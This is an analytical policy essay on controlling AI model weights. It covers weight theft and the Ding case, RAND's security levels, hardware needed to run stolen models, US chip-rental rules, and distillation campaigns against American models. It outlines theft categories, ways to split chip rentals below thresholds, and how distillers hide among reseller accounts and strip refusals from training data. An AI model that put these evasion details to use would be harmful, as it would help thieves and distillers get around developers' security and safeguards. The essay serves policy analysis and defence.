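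A ban could realistically keep a dangerous model away from most Americans. But an export control is meant to keep it away from foreign adversaries, whom American platforms and cloud companies are least able to stop once the file is public. A 2025 Just Security article similarly argued that controlling American open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded them, which would end open access, and that adversaries could still get the weights through theft or middlemen.

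The industry opposed a ban too. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Meta and Mistral, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models of their own and that prohibition is the wrong answer. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models.

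Some proposals would have discouraged use without a formal ban. The Stack's *Open models, closed thinking* reports that an OpenAI executive suggested telling every agency to issue informal guidance that "creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Such guidance might deter a bank with a cautious legal department, but it would not deter a hacker.

Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would have "effectively banned" American companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE. It is not obvious how a listing would legally have this effect, because the list restricts what exporters may supply to an organisation, and someone who downloads a published file supplies nothing. Companies might still have avoided the models for fear of breaking the rules.

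Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October 2026 the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation. The government was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases, which are much easier to enforce because it only has to control what its own agencies buy.

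## Theft of weights from AI companies

Weights from Meta and Mistral leaked after the companies had shared them with outsiders. A company that shares its weights with nobody can still lose them to a thief, who may be a foreign hacker or an employee. American prosecutors have described in detail how Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential files from the company in 2022 and 2023. Ding took no weights, but the case gives some idea of how long a company might take to notice if someone did.

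### The Ding case

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding later founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

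The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, none of which includes model weights. The categories cover Google's own AI chips, the machines it built around those chips and around graphics processors bought from another company, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a networking card. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* also describes the jury's findings as thefts of hardware and software designs.

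Google's precautions were reasonable by ordinary standards. It logged employees' file transfers, monitored certain data leaving its network, and limited each set of secrets to staff who needed it for their work. Even so, it took 19 months to discover the first upload. In December 2023, it detected within six days a separate upload that Ding had made from China to a second account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

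After learning that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, Google searched his past activity on its network. It found the earlier uploads, which went back to May 2022, only on about 29 December.

Google searched Ding's history three weeks after interviewing him. The Department of Justice says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which puts the download after the interview. If Google had searched his history on the day of the interview, it would have known about the uploads before he made that copy. The FBI searched his home soon after Google found the uploads, on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

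In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of that proof but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the Chinese government. The evidence "merely suggested" that Ding had come to want to profit from the theft, according to the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

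Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

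The thief in this case was easy to identify once someone read Google's logs. But prosecutors failed to show that he acted for a government, even though they had his devices, his accounts and his company's internal documents. They would have far less evidence against a hacker abroad.

Punishment came more than four years after the first upload, and a year in prison may not deter an engineer who expects to get rich. Prosecutors also did not need an export control to obtain that sentence. Trade-secret law already makes it a crime to steal a company's confidential files, wherever they end up, so a control on weights would mostly add another charge against a thief within reach of American courts.

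### No developer has reported stolen weights

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly reported a theft of model weights from its systems. The leaks RAND counted in its 2024 report were of Meta and Mistral models.

Model weights may have been stolen without any public report. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer might not know that it had lost its weights, or might know and say nothing. But a thief who posted a leading closed model online or sold it widely would probably be noticed. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen such a model and distributed it widely, but weak evidence that no intelligence service is secretly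 using one.

### RAND's five security levels

Companies and officials often use a scale from RAND's 2024 report to discuss how well a developer guards its weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, among others, and compiled 38 ways someone might steal weights. It kept a method on the list if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if enough of the experts vouched for it.

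RAND groups the methods of stealing weights into nine categories. Four are familiar from ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing login credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems (including copying a model through its answers), using unusual routes into data and networks, breaking in physically, attacking through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. RAND lists so many because strong protection against one category does not protect against the others.

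The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. RAND used these ratings to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each named for the class of attacker it should stop. A safeguard usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Each level also includes all the safeguards of the levels below it.

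| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Skilled individuals, and capable groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
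| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The best-resourced states, at full effort |

At SL2 a company keeps its weights on servers and off employees' laptops, logs every sensitive use and pays outsiders to test its defences. These measures do not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses this risk by giving far fewer people access to the weights and requiring them to work through software designed to make copying difficult. This is practical because most people who use a model in their work do not need to read the whole weights file. SL4 moves the weights into isolated storage, adds guards and detailed records of who enters, and bans personal devices nearby.

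Ding was an insider, so a company would need SL3 to stop someone like him from taking weights. Design documents are harder to restrict because many engineers need to read them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to that kind of knowledge, with 44 methods of theft. They note that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some secrets.

The scale is less exact than it looks. The ratings are a rough average of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They also disagreed widely about physical intrusion, suppliers and spies. RAND describes its lists of safeguards as estimated minimum requirements, not a complete standard. A company could therefore implement every SL4 measure and still lose its weights to an attacker that SL4 is meant to stop.

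### Slowing a copy down

One SL4 measure takes advantage of the size of the weights file. The company limits how much data can leave the system that holds the weights, and enforces the limit in hardware so that an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it. The chips inside the system can still exchange data at full speed.

A one-terabyte file (8 × 10^12 bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send through a channel limited to 1 megabit (10^6 bits) a second. The table shows how long it takes under looser limits.

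| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

Like the output caps in the diffusion rule, the limit only gives the company time to notice a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the company does. Google caught Ding's December upload within six days. In that time, a thief using the whole of a 1-megabit channel could send about 65 gigabytes, or 6.5 percent of the file, which is not enough to run the model. But Google took 19 months to find Ding's earlier uploads, long enough to send the whole file six times at that rate.

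A limit also constrains the business, since a popular service would need more than 1 megabit a second, especially if it handled images and video. The company can add channels, but a thief who controlled ten of them could take the file in nine days. A tight limit is easier to set on a research system with a few hundred users than on a product with millions.

The weights may also be stored in several places. RAND considered five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. The limit has to apply in all five. A forgotten backup on an ordinary server would lack this protection, and RAND lists stealing less secure copies as one way thieves get around a company's main defences.

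An employee whose job includes moving weights between systems may be able to send them through a channel that the limit does not cover. At SL3, RAND recommends letting few people move weights and requiring more than one person to approve sensitive actions. Guards, locked rooms and the ban on personal devices are the defenses against anyone who tries to carry a copy out of the building.

The bandwidth limit does not protect small secrets. Ding stole roughly 2,000 pages, which at 3,000 characters a page is about 6 megabytes of text. Sending that over the 1-megabit-per-second channel would take 48 seconds. Diagrams might have made the files a hundred times larger, but sending them would still have taken less than an hour and a half.

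### How well companies guard their weights

Outsiders can read the leading developers' security promises but have much less evidence of how well the developers keep them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, notes that several companies have published frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. None of these commitments is legally binding.

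Some AI companies have tightened their security. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections because it could not rule out that its newest Claude model would help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic said the protections included early limits on outgoing data and were chiefly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is a lower goal than SL4. Google also tightened its security after concluding that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

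The frameworks are difficult to compare. Those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on various standards, including RAND's levels, the National Security Agency's guidance and NIST 800-53, the federal catalogue that the diffusion rule also used. The companies differ in how they measure a model's abilities, which results trigger stronger security, and which safeguards they then add. Two companies could both say they had met their own standards while protecting their weights very differently.

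Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading laboratories who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a wish not to slow down. These accounts date from 2024, and people who have left a company may know only part of its security work. Mitch and colleagues themselves interviewed few current employees of AI companies. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the practices required by its lower security levels, which are meant to stop only less capable attackers.

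All this is consistent with AI companies being able to stop ordinary criminals while still developing their defenses against insiders. There is no good public evidence that any of them could reliably keep out a leading intelligence service.

### If a state can steal the file

Critics conclude that a control is pointless if the states it targets, above all China, can steal the weights instead of applying for a licence. Much in RAND's report supports them. It cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and it lists serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had spent heavily on security. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89 percent of the time.

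Defenders of controls can answer that the danger of theft is a reason to require better security, which controls can do. A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales, but other people would suffer most of the harm if a hostile government used the model for cyberattacks or weapons. The developer therefore has a reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

Mitch and colleagues point out that companies competing to release better models may see security as slowing them down, and may be even less willing to accept the delay if they think their rivals are avoiding it. A security rule that applied to all of them would remove that concern about rivals.

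The risk of theft is a good argument for regulating security, but a weaker one for doing it through export controls. The diffusion rule's conditions applied to data centres abroad. An American company could have trained and stored a model in the United States without meeting any of those conditions, and a thief can choose the least protected copy.

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to improve security, none of which uses export licences. They expect the most security from a law that would let the government inspect developers of high-risk models, test their defences by attacking them, and suspend the operations of those that failed. They also expect this law to impose the heaviest burden on the industry, and they warn that strict rules could shut out smaller companies or help foreign competitors that face none. They looked at similar schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals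 and health care, but found too little public data to establish which had produced the best security. It is plausible that mandatory standards would make weights safer, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

Defenders can also argue that stealing a model is more expensive and riskier than buying one. According to RAND, even the most advanced states rarely carry out their best-resourced operations, because these need large sums and teams that can tailor their work to a single target. A failed attempt may expose methods that the state was using elsewhere. A thief also has to work out how to run the model without the seller's help, and cannot order the next version.

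RAND cautions that the full cost of developing an attack overstates what a state pays for one more operation, since the state already has the staff and tools and can reuse them. An agency that remains undetected in a developer's network might also collect each new model as it appears.

The comparison with buying is also weak because developers that sell hosted access have little reason to sell copies of the weights to anyone, with or without a control. A foreign government that gave up on theft would be more likely to use an open model, or to train its own on a closed model's answers, than to look for a seller. Making theft harder is still worthwhile, but the control contributes to this only through the security it requires.

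AI's growing hacking ability strains all of these defences because it may give criminals skills that only states had when RAND drew up its security levels.

A licence requirement without security behind it would do almost nothing to stop a capable intelligence service, as critics argue, but they go too far when they treat theft as certain. Good security narrows the possible thieves from anyone with some skill to a few governments willing to make a special effort, and it forces those governments to choose which targets deserve that effort. That would be useful enforcement against most of the world. Against China, it might only delay theft, and the length of the delay would depend on whether the developer noticed the intruder before the copy was complete.

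## Chips needed to run a stolen model

A thief who has copied all of a model's weights still needs a computer powerful enough to run them. Defenders of the controls call this a second line of defence, because American law also restricts the chips that run large models best. If stolen weights were useless without those chips, a leak would matter much less than critics suppose. On 19 November 2026, BIS tried to strengthen this defence with a rule on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Whether such a rule can contain a stolen model depends first on how many chips the thief needs.

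### One server or thousands

A large model runs quickly only if all its weights fit into the chips' own memory. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least eight of them, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Manufacturers commonly sell these chips in servers of eight, so one server is enough.

That leaves 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results that the server stores for every conversation in progress. The amount per conversation varies widely with the model and the length of the text, but if each takes 2 gigabytes, the server can handle 64 at a time. That is far too few for a public chatbot, but a group of hackers could keep 64 AI agents running continuously.

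Suppose 10 million people use the model every day and 1 percent of them are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment. The operator then has to handle 100,000 conversations at once, which takes 1,563 such servers, or about 12,500 chips. A skilled operator would spread each copy of the weights over several servers to free memory for conversations. Even then, the conversations alone would fill the memory of more than 1,400 chips.

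A thief willing to accept slower output could run a stolen model without AI chips. An ordinary server can hold a terabyte of weights in conventional memory and run the model on its main processor. Its speed depends mainly on how fast it can read the weights, and many large models use only a small part of them for each token. If the server has to read 32 gigabytes per token and its memory supplies 500 gigabytes a second, it can produce about 15 tokens a second at best, which is faster than most people read. If the model used the full terabyte for each token, the server would produce one token every two seconds.

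Stolen weights can be useful even without controlled hardware. Lacking that hardware limits how many people or agents can use the model at once, and how fast, but does little to stop someone from possessing it or misusing it on a small scale.

### The rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, the US has required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies even if the company itself is located elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre, because BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export.

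The new rule controls the chips and doesn't declare renting to be an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that will provide "significant" computing power to one of these companies. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says this narrows the old advice without entirely overturning it.

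The rule also applies to chips that left the United States before anyone planned to rent them to a Chinese company. If a data centre later takes on a Chinese company as a customer, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider each application on its merits.

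"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's figure by multiplying how many trillion operations it can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 15,840. A data centre could therefore rent out 94 full servers, or 752 H200s, without exceeding the threshold. The table assumes that each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, and that each server holds its own copy of the model.

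| Use of a one-terabyte model | H200 chips | Power | Conversations at once | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 | 12 kilowatts | 64 | 1 percent |
| Largest rental below the threshold | 752 | 1.1 megawatts | 6,000 | 99 percent |
| Public service with 10 million daily users | 12,500 | 19 megawatts | 100,000 | More than 16 times |

The threshold makes more sense as a limit on training than on running models. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, a common level in practice, 752 H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for a controlled model, and a little over a year to perform 10^25. BIS says it chose a level of computing power that could be used to train or run advanced models, but a stolen model is already trained and can run on one server.

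A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips unusually likely to be diverted. This requirement applies regardless of how much computing power a Chinese customer will use. It exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, provided the exporter reports the transaction. BIS would therefore learn of many shipments to these countries before they left, through either a licence application or a report. The diffusion rule did not arrange similar notice for exports of weights.

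### Checking who rents the chips

BIS expects companies to do most of the checking. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by someone in China or another embargoed country. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape liability by avoiding obvious questions. But Cadence's customer hid behind an alias for five years even though Cadence technicians had visited the customer's campus, and a tenant who rents computing power over the internet doesn't have to meet anyone.

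Some of the rule's distinctions would also be hard to check from outside. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same danger. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but may need the tenant's software and logs to tell whether the chips are running a recommender system or a language model. The tenant could switch from one to the other without moving any equipment.

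The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A customer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators without crossing the threshold at any of them. Splitting the chips this way would seriously hamper training, in which chips constantly exchange results. It would matter much less for running a finished model, because separate servers can answer separate requests.

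A criminal group would not even have to split its order. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, one eight-chip server costs $576 a day. Under red flag 28 in the diffusion rule, cloud providers were supposed to ask some customers what they planned to do with a model. But the new checks mainly cover who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so they are unlikely to reveal that a small customer has uploaded stolen weights.

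The penalties are stronger. As under the diffusion rule, BIS can cut an operator off from new chips. It also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing under American export rules. That gives governments such as Singapore's or Malaysia's a reason to police data centres that BIS can rarely visit. Punishing earlier rentals may be harder because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about their legal status can be contested.

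The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for enforcing the rule but didn't write it, which is also unusual. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen. BIS's investigators will have to apply a threshold and exemptions that other departments designed, though this doesn't make the rule unenforceable.

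Legitimate companies have already reacted. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item about data from the chip research firm of that name, reports that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule appeared. The rule may not have caused all of this, but the scale suggests that large providers take it seriously. The firm also thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run them overseas, which would fit a threshold that restricts large clusters more than scattered servers.

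### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies when someone exports a chip, sends it on to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips never leave the United States.

The 2018 export law gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend that power to remote access, so BIS could require a licence to rent chips, wherever they were. The government would not have to argue that using a machine over the internet counts as an export, a question that also arises with hosted access to models.

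The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It had apparently not become law by 26 June, when Congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar were still describing rented computing as a major gap in export law. It is unclear whether the Senate has acted since.

Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). That could help with detection, but a provider would have to suspect misuse first, and reporting a good customer would cost it money.

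Neither bill would have much effect on an intelligence service that had stolen a model. If the service had its own chips, it would have little reason to put the weights on an American company's server, where staff might notice them.

### Chips inside China

China has plenty of chips, including many that American law was meant to keep out. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis's data indicate more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million H200s. The true number may be lower because newer chips draw more power, but each newer chip also does more computation.

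This is one firm's estimate, but it would have to be 100,000 times too high for China to lack the eight chips needed to run a stolen model. Even the public service in the table, with 10 million daily users, would use little more than 1 percent of the supply.

Large chip purchases do not necessarily expose smugglers in time to stop them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, the controls failed to stop a trade in heavy, expensive machines from a single American supplier, and that would strengthen Matthew Eitel's doubts about controlling files.

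China can also get some of these chips legally. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for sales to China of chips below a certain performance level, including the H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the seller to show that the United States has enough of the chips and that the sale would not delay American customers' orders. A Chinese company might therefore buy the server in this example with the US government's permission.

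China also makes its own AI chips, and the United States has no practical way to stop people from using them there. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight would barely hold a one-terabyte model and 16 would hold it comfortably. If Chinese chips are slower or scarcer than Nvidia's, that will hinder a national AI service far more than it hinders a small team of government hackers.

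Hardware controls can still reduce what China gains from a theft. A government that wanted a stolen model to do the work of a million researchers or hackers would need a great many chips for months at a time, and it couldn't use those chips to train its own models. The fewer chips it had, the larger the share of them this would take up. But the controls would have to keep far more chips out of China than they appear to have so far, judging by SemiAnalysis's figure.

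### Finding a server and finding a file

Khawam thinks export controls can still work at "chokepoints", and chips are an obvious candidate. Few companies can make the best chips, and a model's user needs them for as long as the model runs, whether the weights were stolen or downloaded legally.

Chips are much easier to find than weights. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and has serial numbers that an official can compare with shipping records. Unlike a file, it can be in only one place, so an official who finds it in the right building knows that nobody has smuggled it elsewhere.

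The advantage shrinks as the operation gets smaller. A site that draws 19 megawatts needs a large building, industrial cooling and a large grid connection, all of which are hard to hide. One server draws roughly as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car and would fit in an office building's computer room. BIS could hardly search every such room in a friendly country, let alone in China.

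Finding the server doesn't reveal whether it is running a stolen model or an open one that anybody may download. To tell them apart with a fingerprint test, an investigator would need a search warrant or the operator's cooperation. BIS can press for that cooperation only if the operator depends on American chips.

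## Distillation of US models

A company that wants the abilities of a closed model can distil it, by training its own model on answers bought through hosted access, without stealing the weights or finding a server to run them on. How far this undermines a control on weights depends on how much one model can learn from another's answers and whether a developer can tell which customers are collecting answers for this purpose.

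### How one model learns from another

Distillation began as a way to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, 2015) trained a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gave to every possible answer, not just the right one. The method also suits language models, which write by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 9 percent and Melbourne 1 percent. A textbook would supply only Canberra, while the probabilities also show that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne.

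Both networks compute a score zᵢ for each option and convert the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature gives unlikely options more weight. At T = 2, the teacher's probabilities in the example become about 70, 22 and 7 percent. Training then adjusts the student, at the same temperature, to make this loss as small as possible:

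L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for an option and qᵢ is the student's. At T = 1, a student that gives the three cities 60, 30 and 10 percent has a loss of 0.59. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.36, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the trainers know the correct answers, they can improve the result by adding a smaller term to the loss that rewards the student for getting them right.

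The full probabilities carry a lot of information. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network that read handwritten digits made 67 mistakes on a test, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test.

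Outsiders usually can't train a model this way. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 analysis by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that hosted services don't give customers the information this training requires. Customers receive only text, in which each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. The loss for that token is −log q, where q is the probability the student gave it. Averaged over enough draws, this approaches the full loss at T = 1, so a student could in principle learn the same thing from sampled answers. But the customer in the example would have to ask about 100 times to see Melbourne once, and a long answer has far too many possible versions to collect.

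### What the student learns

Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was appealing because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and reuse it.

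The student learns skills that the teacher's answers demonstrate, but it does not receive the teacher's weights and learns little about subjects the prompts didn't cover. Its developer still needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the teacher's safeguards may not carry over either. A distiller can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data.

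Distillers most want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which Anthropic normally shows customers only in summary. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Training on summaries still produced a good score, but the comparison doesn't show how much of either score came from distillation, because the student model may already have been able to do many of the tasks before training.

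### From DeepSeek to the September advisory

Suspicion first centred on DeepSeek. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's hosted service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday.

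American developers gave more detail in February 2026. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told a House committee it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, including by new methods. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic published the largest figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic did not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three had gone through resellers.

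In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He named no companies, but promised to share intelligence with American developers and to consider ways of punishing those responsible. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to list the companies involved and would authorise sanctions on them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). China's embassy said it opposed "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and that China took intellectual property seriously.

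American officials raised the distillation of US models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation by pointing out that it is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement", and says that DeepSeek's famous training cost left out the cost of the extracted data. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably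 aware of the campaigns, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

Some of the advisory's details conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 after their first release, so it could have distilled newer models for the updates, but not within the dates the advisory gives. The advisory may be wrong only about the dates, but the mistake is a reason not to rely too heavily on its account of which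 models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described much bigger campaigns than those of February. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million across five campaigns.

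### Telling a distiller from a customer

February's 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. If a typical account lasted three months, it sent about seven requests a day, fewer than a programmer might send in an hour, though the requests were probably distributed less evenly. Resellers also mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a single account could look like one ordinary user or several.

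Distillation is hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search for such requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

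Investigators look for links between accounts. Anthropic found DeepSeek accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and it traced some to particular researchers. Information attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

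Alibaba's alleged campaign was more conspicuous. At its peak, it generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 860 per account each day, more than the average account in February's campaigns sent in total. Even so, a legitimate customer running automated agents could match that rate, which is about one request every 100 seconds.

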